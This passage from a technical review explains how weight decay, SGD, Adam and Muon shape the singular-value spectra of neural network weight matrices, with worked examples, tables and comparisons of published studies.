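Kobayashi and colleagues measured pseudo-rank, which they define as the smallest fraction of the singular values, counting from the largest, that makes up at least 95 percent of their sum. Pseudo-rank mostly reflects the tail of the spectrum. For example, a matrix with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1 has the maximum pseudo-rank of 1, although its stable rank is only 1.375 out of a possible 4.

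They trained transformers with 125 million parameters on the Pile, a large text collection, using AdamW, and varied λ only in the attention layers. The pseudo-rank of both products fell as λ rose. At λ = 0.1, a common default for language models, it was noticeably lower than without weight decay.

They also found that the paired attention matrices in Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, nearly satisfy the condition AᵀA = BᵀB. This is weak evidence that weight decay lowered their rank, because random matrices of that width, drawn at the same scale, nearly satisfy the condition before training begins.

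*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement, with the same definition of rank, on larger models: Llama-2 models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters and an OLMo-2 model with 1.5 billion. When the OLMo-2 model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the query-key and value-output products were both close to full rank at λ = 0.1. Raising λ to 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product but left the value-output product close to full rank. In the Llama-2 models, the rank of the value-output product was stable up to λ = 1.0. At higher values it collapsed, and performance also dropped sharply.

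The query-key product was the more sensitive of the two, although the theory fits it less well. Llama-2 and OLMo-2 rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on word position before comparing them, so the comparison depends on those angles as well as on W_KᵀW_Q.

The two groups disagree about the effect of λ = 0.1 on rank, and the length of the runs may be part of the reason. The batch sizes imply that Kobayashi's runs lasted about 100,000 steps, ten times the 1/(ηλ) steps that weight decay needs to take effect at the peak learning rate. Han's OLMo-2 runs lasted about 14,000 steps, while 1/(ηλ) was 25,000. But Han and colleagues also found that the fully trained public OLMo-2 model, which ran for far longer, was close to full rank.

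Their own OLMo-2 model trained on 140 tokens per parameter had a lower rank at λ = 0.1 than either the shorter run or the public model. They suspect the learning-rate schedule caused this, because the longer run held its learning rate constant before lowering it at the end, while the other two lowered it gradually along a cosine curve. If so, models with the same weight decay can differ in rank because of their schedules.

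### Whether the change in shape is neutral

Some of the change that weight decay makes to the factors does not affect the network's outputs. If A has diagonal entries (4, 1) and B has (1, 4), their product has (4, 4). Two factors that both have (2, 2) give the same product, so the network's outputs are identical on every input. The sum of squares is 34 for the first pair and 16 for the second, so weight decay moves the factors towards the second pair, which flattens the spectrum of A.

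Removing modes from the product does change the function. In the earlier example, moving from (5, 1, 0.3) to (4.5, 0.5, 0) raises the training loss from 0 to 0.295. Performance on new data can get better or worse. Andriianov and colleagues penalized the nuclear norm of each weight matrix directly, so that each step subtracts about ηλ from every singular value instead of multiplying it by 1 − ηλ. In a language model with 257 million parameters, this lowered the average effective rank by a factor of 2.17 compared with no decay and raised the validation loss (the loss on held-out text) by 1.10 percent. On handwritten digits with 60 percent of the training labels replaced at random, accuracy on correctly labelled test images was up to 17.8 percentage points higher than with ordinary weight decay, and the networks memorized fewer of the wrong labels.

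For ordinary weight decay in attention layers, the evidence of harm is thinner. Kobayashi and colleagues report perplexity, the exponential of the loss, for five values of λ in the attention layers combined with five in the feed-forward layers. These are three of the rows:

| Feed-forward λ | Attention λ = 0 | Attention λ = 0.1 | Attention λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
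| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

In all five rows, perplexity was lowest at an attention λ of 0.1. Raising λ to 0.25 increased perplexity by between 0.03 and 0.12, with standard errors of up to 0.03 for these settings. Perplexity therefore improved as rank first fell, then worsened slightly as rank fell further. Changing λ in the feed-forward layers affected perplexity more.

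Han and colleagues found larger effects, whose direction depended on training length. At 20 tokens per parameter, validation loss was lowest at a λ between 0.5 and 1.0, depending on the model, so a moderate drop in rank came with better models. At 140 tokens per parameter, the loss rose from 2.6088 at λ = 0.1 to 2.6208 at 0.3 and 2.7064 at 1.0.

After fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, however, the 140-token models with λ = 0.3 and 1.0 did better than the one with λ = 0.1, and the one with λ = 0.3 did best. Han and colleagues use "plasticity" to mean this ability to learn from further training. They suggest that a lower attention rank may contribute to plasticity by keeping the model from fitting noise, but they describe the link as correlational. Weight decay also changes the size of the matrices and how fast they rotate, and no experiment in either paper changed the rank alone. The differences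 in loss do show that these models compute different functions.

### Why single matrices can keep their shape

These results seem to conflict with those of Fan and colleagues, who found that doubling λ lowered the spectra of individual language-model matrices almost uniformly. The experiments differ in several ways:

| | Matrices | Range of λ | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Single feed-forward matrices | Doubled | Constant learning rate, until sizes settled |
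| Kobayashi and colleagues | Attention products | 0 to 0.25 | About 100,000 steps, falling learning rate |
| Han and colleagues, OLMo-2 at 20 tokens per parameter | Attention products | 0 to 1.0 | About 14,000 steps, falling learning rate |

The choice of matrix probably matters most. The feed-forward matrices have a nonlinear function between them, so they do not act purely as a product and the nuclear-norm argument does not apply to them directly. Even when two matrices do form a product, the effect is weaker in each matrix than in the product. When the two factors are balanced, the singular values of each are the square roots of the product's. If weight decay widens the ratio between two singular values of the product from 4 to 9, the ratio in each factor widens only from 2 to 3.

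The studies also use different ranges of λ. In Han's models, a tenfold increase halved the query-key rank, so a doubling would probably have a much smaller effect, which would be hard to see in Fan's averaged curves.

Longer training could lower the pseudo-rank by fading the initial weights, but this can't be the main explanation for the drop in the query-key product. The initial weights faded just as much in the value-output product, whose rank hardly changed. Fading could still have some effect, because random initial weights fill in the tail of the spectrum, and removing them could lower the pseudo-rank without any effect from the product. In Han's 20-token OLMo-2 runs, the learning rate averaged about 0.00022, so about 73 percent of the initial weights remained at λ = 0.1 but only 4 percent at λ = 1.0. Fan's models ran until the initial weights no longer mattered.

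Outside language models, weight decay changes the shape of individual matrices' spectra. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that higher weight decay lowers the effective rank of individual matrices while preserving their top singular values, until too much decay shrinks the whole matrix towards zero. In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026), simple networks trained to predict numerical values showed a low-rank bias at a weight decay of λ = 0.001 but not at 0.0001 or below.

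The product argument may explain part of this, because it becomes stronger with depth. Kobayashi and colleagues show that in a chain of L linear layers, the squared penalty on the layers acts as a penalty on the whole product's singular values, each raised to the power 2/L. With four layers, this penalizes the square roots of the singular values, which affects small ones even more heavily than the nuclear norm does. Gradient noise may explain the rest. Fan and colleagues expect their scaling rule to hold when gradients are very noisy, as in next-word prediction. With less noise, weight decay mainly counteracts a consistent gradient, and the modes with the weakest support from that gradient shrink the most.

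## How SGD and Adam leave different spectra

SGD and Adam produce different spectra from the same data and starting weights. In small test networks, SGD leaves the random starting spectrum almost unchanged or adds a single large singular value, while Adam produces a heavy tail, with many singular values spread far above the rest. The cause could be random noise in the gradients, or the networks could be learning different features under each optimizer. Experiments so far suggest that the cause is more likely to be the consistent part of the gradient, and how Adam rescales it, than noise.

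### How gradient noise moves singular values

SGD computes each gradient on a small random batch, so every step contains the average gradient over all the data plus a random error. The error averages to zero, but its effect on the singular values doesn't. In the earlier example, a small off-diagonal entry pushed the singular values 4 and 2 slightly apart. An entry of the opposite sign pushes them apart by the same amount, so the effects add up instead of cancelling.

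Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *From SGD to Spectra*, combine these effects in one equation. They assume that the noise is independent and equally strong in every entry of an m by n matrix, with m at least as large as n:

dσₖ = [−η uₖᵀGvₖ + ηD((m − n + 1)/(2σₖ) + Σⱼ≠ₖ σₖ/(σₖ² − σⱼ²))] dt + √(2ηD) dβₖ

Here G is the average gradient, D is the strength of the noise and dβₖ is a random kick with mean zero.

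- The drift from the loss, −ηuₖᵀGvₖ, is the first-order change that the average gradient causes.
- The noise term, √(2ηD) dβₖ, jitters each singular value at random.
- The sum over j is the repulsion between singular values. It grows as a gap closes: a value of 1.1 feels a push from a neighbour at 1.0 about 16 times as strong as the push a value of 4 feels from a neighbour at 2.
- The term with 1/σₖ pushes singular values away from zero.

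The constants in the published equation are wrong, as a matrix with one column and 100 rows shows. Its only singular value, σ, is the length of the column. Noise adds 2ηD to the mean square of each entry per unit of time, so σ² should grow at 200ηD, but the equation gives 102ηD. The correct terms are (m − n)/σₖ and twice the published repulsion. The correction changes how fast the singular values move, but they still jitter and repel each other.

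Olsen and colleagues also derive the spectrum that results when a steady pull towards smaller values balances the noise. The density of singular values is then proportional to σ^((m−n+1)/2)·exp(−cσ²), where c is a constant. The exponential factor eventually falls faster than any power, so noise of this simple kind produces a compact spectrum without a heavy tail, although they describe the tail as a power law. Between σ = 2/√c and σ = 4/√c, the exponential falls by a factor of about 160,000, while a power law with exponent 3 falls by a factor of 8.

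Their experiments are consistent with this reading. They used the equation to forecast the top eight singular values of a layer in a small image classifier over 800 batches of SGD. The forecasts were close until about batch 300, when a tail began to form. The fitted density also put too few singular values in the tail. Olsen and colleagues suspect that real noise is stronger in some directions than in others, a difference their equation leaves out. They interpret the singular values beyond the random range as learned features that come mostly from the gradient.

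### The ratio of learning rate to batch size

Averaging the gradient over a batch of B examples divides the variance of its noise by B. With learning rate η, the noise in one step therefore has a variance proportional to η²/B, while the expected step from the loss gradient is proportional to η.

Aarts, Lucini and Park (2024), in *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion*, work out where the two balance. (Dyson Brownian motion is the physicists' name for the motion of eigenvalues in a matrix whose entries fluctuate at random.) Let x be a squared singular value that the loss pulls towards a target. Each step adds 2η²g²/B to the variance of x, where g measures the noise from a single example. The pull removes 2ηΩ times the existing variance, where Ω measures how steeply the loss rises around the target. Setting the two equal gives

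variance of x = (η/B)·(g²/Ω).

Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves the spread unchanged, and doubling the learning rate alone widens it by a factor of √2. The formula applies only after x has settled.

They tested the rule on restricted Boltzmann machines, small two-layer models that learn a probability distribution. Each machine had ten units per layer and an exactly known target spectrum, with four pairs of equal values among its ten. They trained 7,500 machines for each combination of learning rate and batch size. Repulsion always split the pairs, so in this case noise alone changed the shape of the spectrum. The average gap grew as the square root of η/B, so quadrupling the ratio doubled the gap.

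In a second test, Aarts, Lucini and Park trained a linear model to copy another linear model. The sampling noise faded as the copy became accurate, so they had to add noise by hand to see the effect. Sampling noise should also fade in any network that fits all its training examples, since each example's gradient then goes to zero.

When noise dominates a gradient entry, Adam divides the entry by the size of that noise, which is proportional to 1/√B. The random part of each step then stays near η at any batch size B, while the consistent part grows with √B. Balancing the two parts gives a variance proportional to η/√B, instead of η/B as with SGD.

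In *Dyson Brownian motion and random matrix dynamics of weight matrices during learning*, Aarts, Hajizadeh and colleagues (2024) note that adaptive step sizes complicate the dependence, so they only observed what happened when they trained a tiny language model with AdamW. They trained the 210,000-parameter model at least 50 times. The key matrices started with the spectrum of a random matrix, a bounded hump called the bulk. By the end, 15 to 25 percent of the spectrum, or about two to four of the sixteen singular values in each matrix, had moved into a tail above the bulk. The bulk had also widened, which they attribute to further random motion.

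The gaps between neighbouring squared singular values followed the pattern typical of random matrices, in which near ties are rare. This is consistent with repulsion, but the untrained matrices already had this pattern, so we can't tell from it how much of the trained spectrum comes from gradient noise.

In larger networks, batch size strongly affects the spectrum, but the cause is hard to isolate. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) reports that an image classifier trained with SGD in batches of 1,000 ended with a spectrum close to random. Smaller batches added outliers, and the smallest, down to 5, produced heavy tails. But the learning rate η was set to 2/B, where B is the batch size, so it rose from 0.002 to 0.4 as the batch shrank from 1,000 to 5. The ratio η/B rose by a factor of 40,000, and each pass over the data took 200 times as many steps. The heavy tails could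 come from the noise, the larger steps or the greater number of steps.

### What Adam does to a rank-one gradient

On the first step, Adam's estimate of each gradient entry's typical size is the entry's own absolute value. Dividing by it leaves only the sign, so every weight moves by exactly η (ignoring the small constant ε).

Suppose the gradient has rank one, so that G = abᵀ for a column a with m entries and a column b with n entries, none of them zero. The sign of aᵢbⱼ is the sign of aᵢ times the sign of bⱼ, so the matrix of signs is sign(a)sign(b)ᵀ, which also has rank one. The columns sign(a) and sign(b) contain only 1s and −1s, so their Euclidean lengths are √m and √n. The matrix's only nonzero singular value is the product of these lengths, √(mn).

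For a = (3, 1) and b = (2, −1), the gradient abᵀ has rows (6, −3) and (2, −1), and its only nonzero singular value is 7.07. The matrix of its signs has rows (1, −1) and (1, −1), and its only nonzero singular value is 2.

The squared singular values of any m by n matrix of signs add up to mn. If the gradient has rank one, the matrix of its signs does too, so that whole total is in one mode. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with η = 0.001, Adam's step then has a singular value of 1. If the signs were random, the largest singular value of the step would be only about 0.063. One Adam step can therefore change a single mode a lot. It also rotates the mode, because the signs of a column point in a different direction from the column. For a long column of normally distributed numbers, the angle between the two is about 37 degrees.

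*Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) proves a version of this result for a gradient with one dominant mode and a small remainder. Real gradients can be quite concentrated. *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping* (2026) reports that a few singular values of the gradient were orders of magnitude larger than the rest in a language model with 124 million parameters. Stupariu and Manolache cite a 2024 observation that the updates of Adam and of SGD with momentum are also often nearly low-rank.

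Taking signs can also flatten a spectrum. The matrix with rows (1, 0.01) and (0.01, −0.0002) is nearly rank one, with singular values of about 1 and 0.0003. Its signs give the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose singular values are both 1.41. When the dominant mode is weak in some entries, the small remainder determines their signs, and Adam enlarges that remainder. So Adam can add one large mode and strengthen many small ones. The balance depends on the gradient and, after the first step, on Adam's running averages.

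### One outlier or a heavy tail

Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, compared optimizers on a problem with a known answer. They trained a network with 1,000 inputs and 1,500 hidden units on 2,000 random examples. The labels depended mainly on a single direction of the input, which they call the teacher's feature, with some random noise added. All the runs started from the same weights.

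| Training method | Learning rate | Final spectrum | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on all the data | 5.0 | Unchanged bulk | 0.364 |
| SGD | 0.1 | Unchanged bulk | 0.369 |
| SGD | 22 | Bulk and one outlier | 0.238 |
| Adam | 0.092 | Heavy tail | 0.211 |
| Linear approximation of the network | – | – | 0.319 |

The last row is a benchmark that keeps only the first-order effect of changing the starting weights, so it cannot learn new features. In another experiment, AdaGrad, an older optimizer that also rescales each weight's update separately, produced heavy tails like Adam's.

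Only Adam and SGD with the large learning rate reached comparable errors. Adam's error was 11 percent lower, and both did far better than the other two runs. Since these two runs had the same kind of spectrum, the comparison can't show that the spectrum changed independently of what the network learned.

The learning rate matters as much as the choice of optimizer. Raising it from 0.1 to 22 under SGD created the outlier and cut the error by 36 percent. In further SGD runs, Wang, Engel and colleagues trained each network until its training loss fell below 0.00001, and the outlier appeared only above a threshold learning rate. These networks therefore had different spectra despite nearly equal training loss, but they had also learned the teacher's direction to different degrees.

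They also explain why a small learning rate leaves the bulk unchanged. For a wide enough network with a fixed output layer, they prove that the total change in the weight matrix stays below a constant times the square root of the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, the square root is about 32, and the random starting matrix has singular values between about 7 and 70. If the constant is 1, the change is too small to reshape the whole spectrum. It could lift one singular value from 70 to 102 or shift all thousand by 1 each.

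Adam moved the weights much further. At its learning rate of 0.092, a single step on a rank-one gradient would have a singular value of 0.092 × √1,500,000, or about 113, well above any singular value of the starting matrix.

### Noise or learned features

Noise was a reasonable explanation for heavy-tailed spectra. In 2020, *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* showed that noise can give individual weights a heavy-tailed distribution. It left open whether the same holds for spectra, and named strong correlations between weights as another possible cause.

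Liu's 2026 experiments showed that heavy tails can form without sampling noise. Liu computed every gradient on the full dataset, using networks much like those of Wang, Engel and colleagues, with 200 to 1,000 inputs and labels that depended on one direction. Adam often produced heavy tails across a range of learning rates, and AdamW with weak weight decay gave very similar results.

Neither plain gradient descent nor signGD, which uses only the signs of the current gradient, met Liu's criterion for a heavy tail at any learning rate he tried. Both could create an outlier at high learning rates, so updates by a rank-one sign matrix can explain the first large mode but not the whole tail. Liu proves that if the gradient keeps the same rank-one direction, Adam's updates stay rank-one, so the tail requires gradients that change direction or have more than one mode. *A Full Adam Theorem for Spectral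 Heavy-Tail Onset* (2026) proves that a tail forms under full-batch Adam in an idealized Gaussian model, but does not claim this for arbitrary gradients.

The contrast between the optimizers may not be absolute. Liu cites papers by Kothapalli and colleagues from 2024 and 2025 in which plain full-batch gradient descent with large steps also produced heavy tails. His own criterion combines several thresholds, and he followed runs for a limited number of steps, so he could have missed a tail that developed more slowly.

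The directions of the large modes are evidence that they contain learned features. In the SGD run with one outlier, the top right singular vector lined up with the teacher's direction, which would not happen with random noise. Wang, Engel and colleagues then used a teacher with five directions. The space spanned by the top 100 singular vectors contained those directions much more fully after training with Adam than after SGD or gradient descent. For SGD, *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026) also derives a random bulk with spikes, and traces the spikes to the accumulated signal from the teacher.

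Optimizers can also change what a network represents internally. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task, one after another. They tuned SGD, AdamW and Shampoo (an optimizer that takes relations between weights into account) separately. The networks trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier tasks, and their internal signals had a lower effective rank. This rank describes the spectrum of the signals rather than that of the weights.

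A heavy tail does not mean that every large mode is a useful feature. One of the SGD runs by Wang, Engel and colleagues ended with a heavy-tailed spectrum and a test loss of 1.475, worse than always predicting the average label. When Liu refitted the output layer of his networks, the test error did not fall steadily as the tail became heavier.

The labels in Liu's experiments also depended on only one input direction, so the many large modes cannot each represent a different feature of the teacher. Some may fit the random label noise, which full-batch training does not remove. Others may come from Adam's rescaling, which spreads a gradient over modes that were barely present in it. Nobody has separated these two sources. Doing so would require training on noiseless labels and then removing the tail modes one at a time.

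## How Muon acts on singular values

Muon makes the singular values of each update nearly equal, so strong and weak directions of the gradient change the weights by about the same amount. Adam changes an update's singular values only indirectly, by rescaling its entries. Whether Muon also makes the singular values of the weights more equal depends on how the updates line up with the weights and with each other over many steps.

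### The steps of a Muon update

Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, describe the version of Muon that they used for a language model with 16 billion parameters. For a weight matrix W with gradient G, each step does the following:

1. Update the momentum matrix: M ← μM + G.
2. Compute O, an approximate polar factor of M.
3. Update the weights: W ← W − η(κO + λW), where κ is a scaling factor and λ is the weight decay.

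With the usual μ = 0.95, a gradient's contribution to M halves about every 14 steps. Liu and colleagues use μM + G instead of M in the second line, which gives the newest gradient extra weight.

Computing an exact singular value decomposition at every step would be too slow. Muon uses Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. It first divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that all the singular values lie between 0 and 1. It then repeats the following replacement, usually five times:

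X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315.

The matrix (XXᵀ)X has the same singular vectors as X, and its singular values are the cubes of X's. Each round therefore keeps the singular vectors and changes every singular value x to ax + bx³ + cx⁵.

With these coefficients, the singular values never settle at 1. A value of 1 becomes 0.70, 1.11, 0.72, 1.09 and 0.70 in successive iterations. *Uniform Spectral Growth and Convergence of Muon in LoRA-Style Matrix Factorization* (Kang, Yun et al., 2026) gives 0.7 to 1.3 as the range where most singular values end up. The polynomial's turning points give a slightly narrower range, 0.68 to 1.20, for all values that start above about 0.0015.

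Values that start much lower don't get there in five rounds. Near zero, the cubic and fifth-power terms are negligible, so each round multiplies a value by 3.4445, and five rounds multiply it by about 485. According to a comment in the nequip software package's copy of the original code, the coefficients maximize this multiplier, which is the polynomial's slope at zero. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar, 2026) illustrates the same problem with the polynomial 2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵, which multiplies small values by only 32 over five rounds.

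| Starting value | After five rounds, a = 3.4445 | After five rounds, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| 0.003 | 1.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.003 |

Magakyan and colleagues call the gentler polynomial the original, but Liu and colleagues attribute the steeper coefficients to the original design. The choice matters because the steeper polynomial raises a starting singular value of 0.003 to near 1, while the gentler one raises it only to near 0.1.

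### How flat the update is in practice

If a 4,096 by 4,096 momentum matrix had equal singular values, each would be 1/64, or about 0.016, after the initial division. In real momentum matrices, the singular values are far from equal. Magakyan and colleagues tracked them in GPT-2-style models with 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the largest model, one singular value was often at least ten times larger than the others, most of which were close to zero.

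After a short initial phase, the median singular value of each momentum matrix settled at a level that was lower in larger models. In layers up to about three quarters of the way through the network, this level scaled roughly as the number of parameters to the power −0.25. In some late layers, the exponent was as low as −0.96. If these trends continued, a model 100 times larger would have medians about 3 times smaller in most layers and up to about 80 times smaller in some late layers. Five rounds of orthogonalization might then leave many singular values of a late layer's update well below 1.

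The directions with the smallest singular values seem to matter little for performance. Magakyan and colleagues removed them from exact polar factors and trained models with what remained. Keeping 90 percent of the directions worked as well as keeping all of them, and keeping half was only slightly worse. Training used text 10 to 20 percent less efficiently with a quarter of the directions, and about 50 percent less efficiently with a tenth. Liu and colleagues likewise found that ten rounds of Newton–Schulz gave a more accurate polar factor than five but no better model. Amsel, Persson and colleagues, who developed a faster-converging alternative called Polar Express, note that speed matters more than precision when this calculation is used in deep learning.

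### Scaling and weight decay

If an A by B matrix has full rank, its exact polar factor has min(A, B) singular values, all equal to 1. The polar factor's squared entries therefore sum to min(A, B). Dividing by the number of entries, AB, and taking the square root gives a root-mean-square entry of 1/√max(A, B), which is about 0.016 for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Liu and colleagues observed that the root-mean-square entry of AdamW's updates, before scaling by the learning rate, is usually 0.2 to 0.4.

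"Muon is Scalable for LLM Training" therefore sets κ = 0.2·√max(A, B), which is 12.8 for this matrix, so that Muon and AdamW can use the same learning rate and weight decay. Muon's original code instead uses √max(1, A/B), which is 1 for any square matrix. Either factor scales all of the update's singular values equally, so the shape of the spectrum stays the same.

Liu and colleagues added decoupled weight decay to Muon because, during long runs, the weights and the layers' outputs grew beyond the range that the 16-bit number format represents precisely. An 800-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens learned faster at first without weight decay, but reached a lower validation loss with it.

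### One step on aligned weights

Suppose W has singular values 10 and 1, and the gradient has singular values 5 and 0.1. Suppose also that the gradient has the same singular vectors as W, with signs such that a descent step increases both of W's singular values. With a step size of 0.5, an exact polar factor and no weight decay, gradient descent adds 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 to the first singular value and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 to the second, while Muon adds 0.5 to each. If the gradient had the opposite sign, both optimizers would subtract these amounts instead.

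| | Step enlarges W | Ratio | Step shrinks W | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | (10, 1) | 10 | (10, 1) | 10 |
| Gradient descent | (12.5, 1.05) | 11.9 | (7.5, 0.95) | 7.9 |
| Muon | (10.5, 1.5) | 7 | (9.5, 0.5) | 19 |

When the step enlarges W, gradient descent concentrates the spectrum, while Muon flattens it because adding the same amount to two unequal singular values brings their ratio closer to 1. Both effects reverse when the step shrinks W. For Muon, this is because subtracting the same amount moves the ratio further from 1.

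If Muon uses five Newton–Schulz iterations instead of the exact polar factor, both singular values of the update are about 0.7. The enlarging step then gives singular values of roughly 10.35 and 1.34, a ratio of 7.7.

Gradient descent can also flatten a spectrum more than Muon does. For example, W might have singular values of 10 and 1, with a gradient of strength 0.1 along the first mode and 5 along the second. If a step of size 0.5 increases both singular values, gradient descent gives (10.05, 3.5), a ratio of 2.9. Muon still gives (10.5, 1.5), a ratio of 7, because it changes both singular values by the same amount, whatever the gradient's strength along each mode. If the update doesn't share W's singular vectors, much of it only rotates those vectors.

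### The bound on the spectral norm

Weight decay limits how large a singular value can become under Muon. Take κ = 1 and an exact polar factor, so that O has a spectral norm of 1. Let s be the spectral norm of W before a step and s′ the norm after it. Because the spectral norm of a sum is at most the sum of the spectral norms,

s′ ≤ (1 − ηλ)s + η, which rearranges to s′ − 1/λ ≤ (1 − ηλ)(s − 1/λ),

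provided that ηλ is at most 1. If s starts below 1/λ, it stays there. If it starts above, the excess shrinks by at least a fraction ηλ at every step. With η = 0.02 and λ = 0.1, the bound is 10, and a spectral norm that starts at 30 falls to about 17 or less after 500 steps.

*Muon is a Nuclear Lion King* proves more generally that if every update has a norm of at most b, the bound is b/λ. In practice, b includes both the scaling factor and the error in the polar factor, so λ alone doesn't determine the bound. With λ = 0.1, singular values of up to 1.2 from Newton–Schulz raise the bound from 10 to 12. Liu and colleagues' scaling factor of 12.8 for a 4,096-wide matrix raises it to 128, or to about 154 with the Newton–Schulz error included.

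The bound doesn't depend on the learning rate, whereas under AdamW the typical size of the weights depends on √(η/λ). But the bound only limits how large a singular value can be, and how close the singular values come to it depends on the gradients.

### Muon as constrained optimization

Chen, Li and Liu (2025) prove in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* that Muon with decoupled weight decay λ is a method for minimizing the loss over matrices whose spectral norm is at most 1/λ. Under their conditions, it converges to a point where no small change within this limit would lower the loss to first order.

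The condition that characterizes these points says a lot about the spectrum. Write the gradient as G = Σ sᵢpᵢqᵢᵀ, with singular values sᵢ and singular vectors pᵢ and qᵢ. Chen and colleagues' condition is equivalent to

Σ sᵢ(1 + λpᵢᵀWqᵢ) = 0.

Because λW has a spectral norm of at most 1, no term in this sum can be negative, so every term is zero. For each nonzero singular value of the gradient, pᵢᵀWqᵢ must therefore equal −1/λ, so W has a singular value of exactly 1/λ in the corresponding direction. The singular values of W below 1/λ belong to directions in which the gradient is zero.

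Suppose the loss is half the squared distance between W and a target matrix with singular values (20, 3, 1), and weight decay is λ = 0.1. Muon caps the singular values at 1/λ = 10, so its solution has singular values (10, 3, 1), a flatter spectrum than the target's. SGD with the same weight decay divides every value by 1.1, giving (18.2, 2.7, 0.91), which shrinks the spectrum without flattening it. Muon's solution also fits the target worse than SGD's, so the two solutions compute different functions as well as having different spectra.

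If a normalization layer directly follows W, the bound may not change the ratios between its singular values. Halving W reduces singular values of (20, 3, 1) to (10, 1.5, 0.5), which satisfies the bound without changing the network's outputs.

The proof assumes an exact polar factor, a smooth loss and gradient noise of limited size. The learning rates must fall towards zero slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, as with a rate proportional to 1/t at step t. Real training runs stop after a limited number of steps, so their weights may still be far from the solution.

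### Why flat updates need not give flat weights

A weight matrix accumulates thousands of updates. Even if every update has a flat spectrum, the spectrum of their sum can be concentrated, because some directions receive the same push at every step while pushes in other directions cancel. The idealized calculation below, made for this report, estimates the size of this effect. It assumes a constant learning rate, exact polar factors and κ = 1, and it ignores momentum.

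If every update pushes a direction the same way with a singular value of 1, that direction's singular value σ becomes (1 − ηλ)σ + η at each step. It stops changing at the bound, σ = 1/λ, where weight decay removes as much as the update adds.

Suppose instead that the updates to an n by n matrix are random and independent. Each update has n singular values of 1, so its squared entries add up to n. As in AdamW's equilibrium, growth from the random updates balances shrinkage from weight decay. This happens when the squared singular values of the weight matrix add up to nη/(2λ), so the typical (root-mean-square) singular value is √(η/(2λ)).

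With learning rate η = 0.02 and weight decay λ = 0.1, the singular value along a direction tends to 10 if the updates there are consistent and to 0.32 if they are random. Because of weight decay, W mainly reflects the updates from about the last 1/(ηλ) = 500 steps. Over that time, consistent updates of size 0.02 add up in proportion to the number of steps, while random ones add up only in proportion to its square root.

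The noisy part also has an uneven spectrum, because adding many independent random polar factors gives a matrix whose spectrum is close to that of an ordinary random matrix. For a large square matrix, the singular values range from near zero to twice the typical value, which is 0.63 here. The sum of the updates therefore has a stable rank of only about n/4, compared with n for each update.

Momentum narrows the gap between steady and noisy directions. Muon averages gradients, which makes consecutive noisy updates resemble each other, and then sets the average's singular values to 1, which gives those updates full size. With μ = 0.95, this could raise the noise level from 0.32 to as much as about 1.9. A steady direction still tends to 10, so its ratio to the noise level could fall from 32 to about 5.

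#### The same calculation for AdamW

Without momentum, AdamW's update is roughly a matrix of signs. If the gradient is steady and rank-one, the sign matrix is also rank-one and has a singular value of n, as in the earlier example of SGD and Adam, so the weight matrix's singular value in that direction tends to n/λ. If the signs are random and independent, a typical weight has size √(η/(2λ)), the equilibrium value derived earlier, and a typical singular value is √n times larger.

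| n = 4,096, η = 0.02, λ = 0.1 | Steady direction | Typical noisy singular value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 10 | 0.32 | 32 |
| AdamW | 40,960 | 20 | 2,024 |

At the same η and λ, the ratio is √n times larger under AdamW than under Muon, or 64 times larger for this matrix. This is a reason to expect AdamW to produce more concentrated spectra than Muon when both receive the same mixture of steady gradients and noise. Liu and colleagues' scaling factor doesn't change the comparison, because it multiplies Muon's steady and noisy values equally. The calculated values aren't predictions, though, because the learning rate is unrealistically high for AdamW and few gradients stay constant throughout training.

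#### Persistence and strength

Under plain SGD with weight decay, a constant gradient of strength g along one mode leads to a singular value of g/λ, so the size of the mode reflects the gradient's strength. Under Muon, the strength drops out. Using the same η and λ as before and starting from zero:

| Gradient along one mode | Singular value under SGD | Singular value under Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Strength 5 at every step | 50 | 10 |
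| Strength 0.1 at every step | 1 | 10 |
| Strength 5 for only 50 steps | 4.8 | 0.95 |

The size of a large singular value under Muon can therefore depend on how long a gradient persisted rather than how strong it was. A weak gradient that lasts for the whole run produces a larger mode than a strong one that lasts for 50 steps. SGD and Muon would rank these three modes differently by size, even though both received the same gradients.

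The strength of a steady gradient still matters when the noise is much larger. For a single weight, Muon uses only the sign of the gradient. If the steady part has strength 1 and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, the gradient has the same sign as the steady part only 54 percent of the time, and the average push is 0.08 instead of the 1 it would be without noise. The weight then tends to an average of 0.8. Doubling the strength of the steady part doubles that average to 1.6. Persistence and strength are therefore hard to separate in directions where individual gradients are mostly noise.

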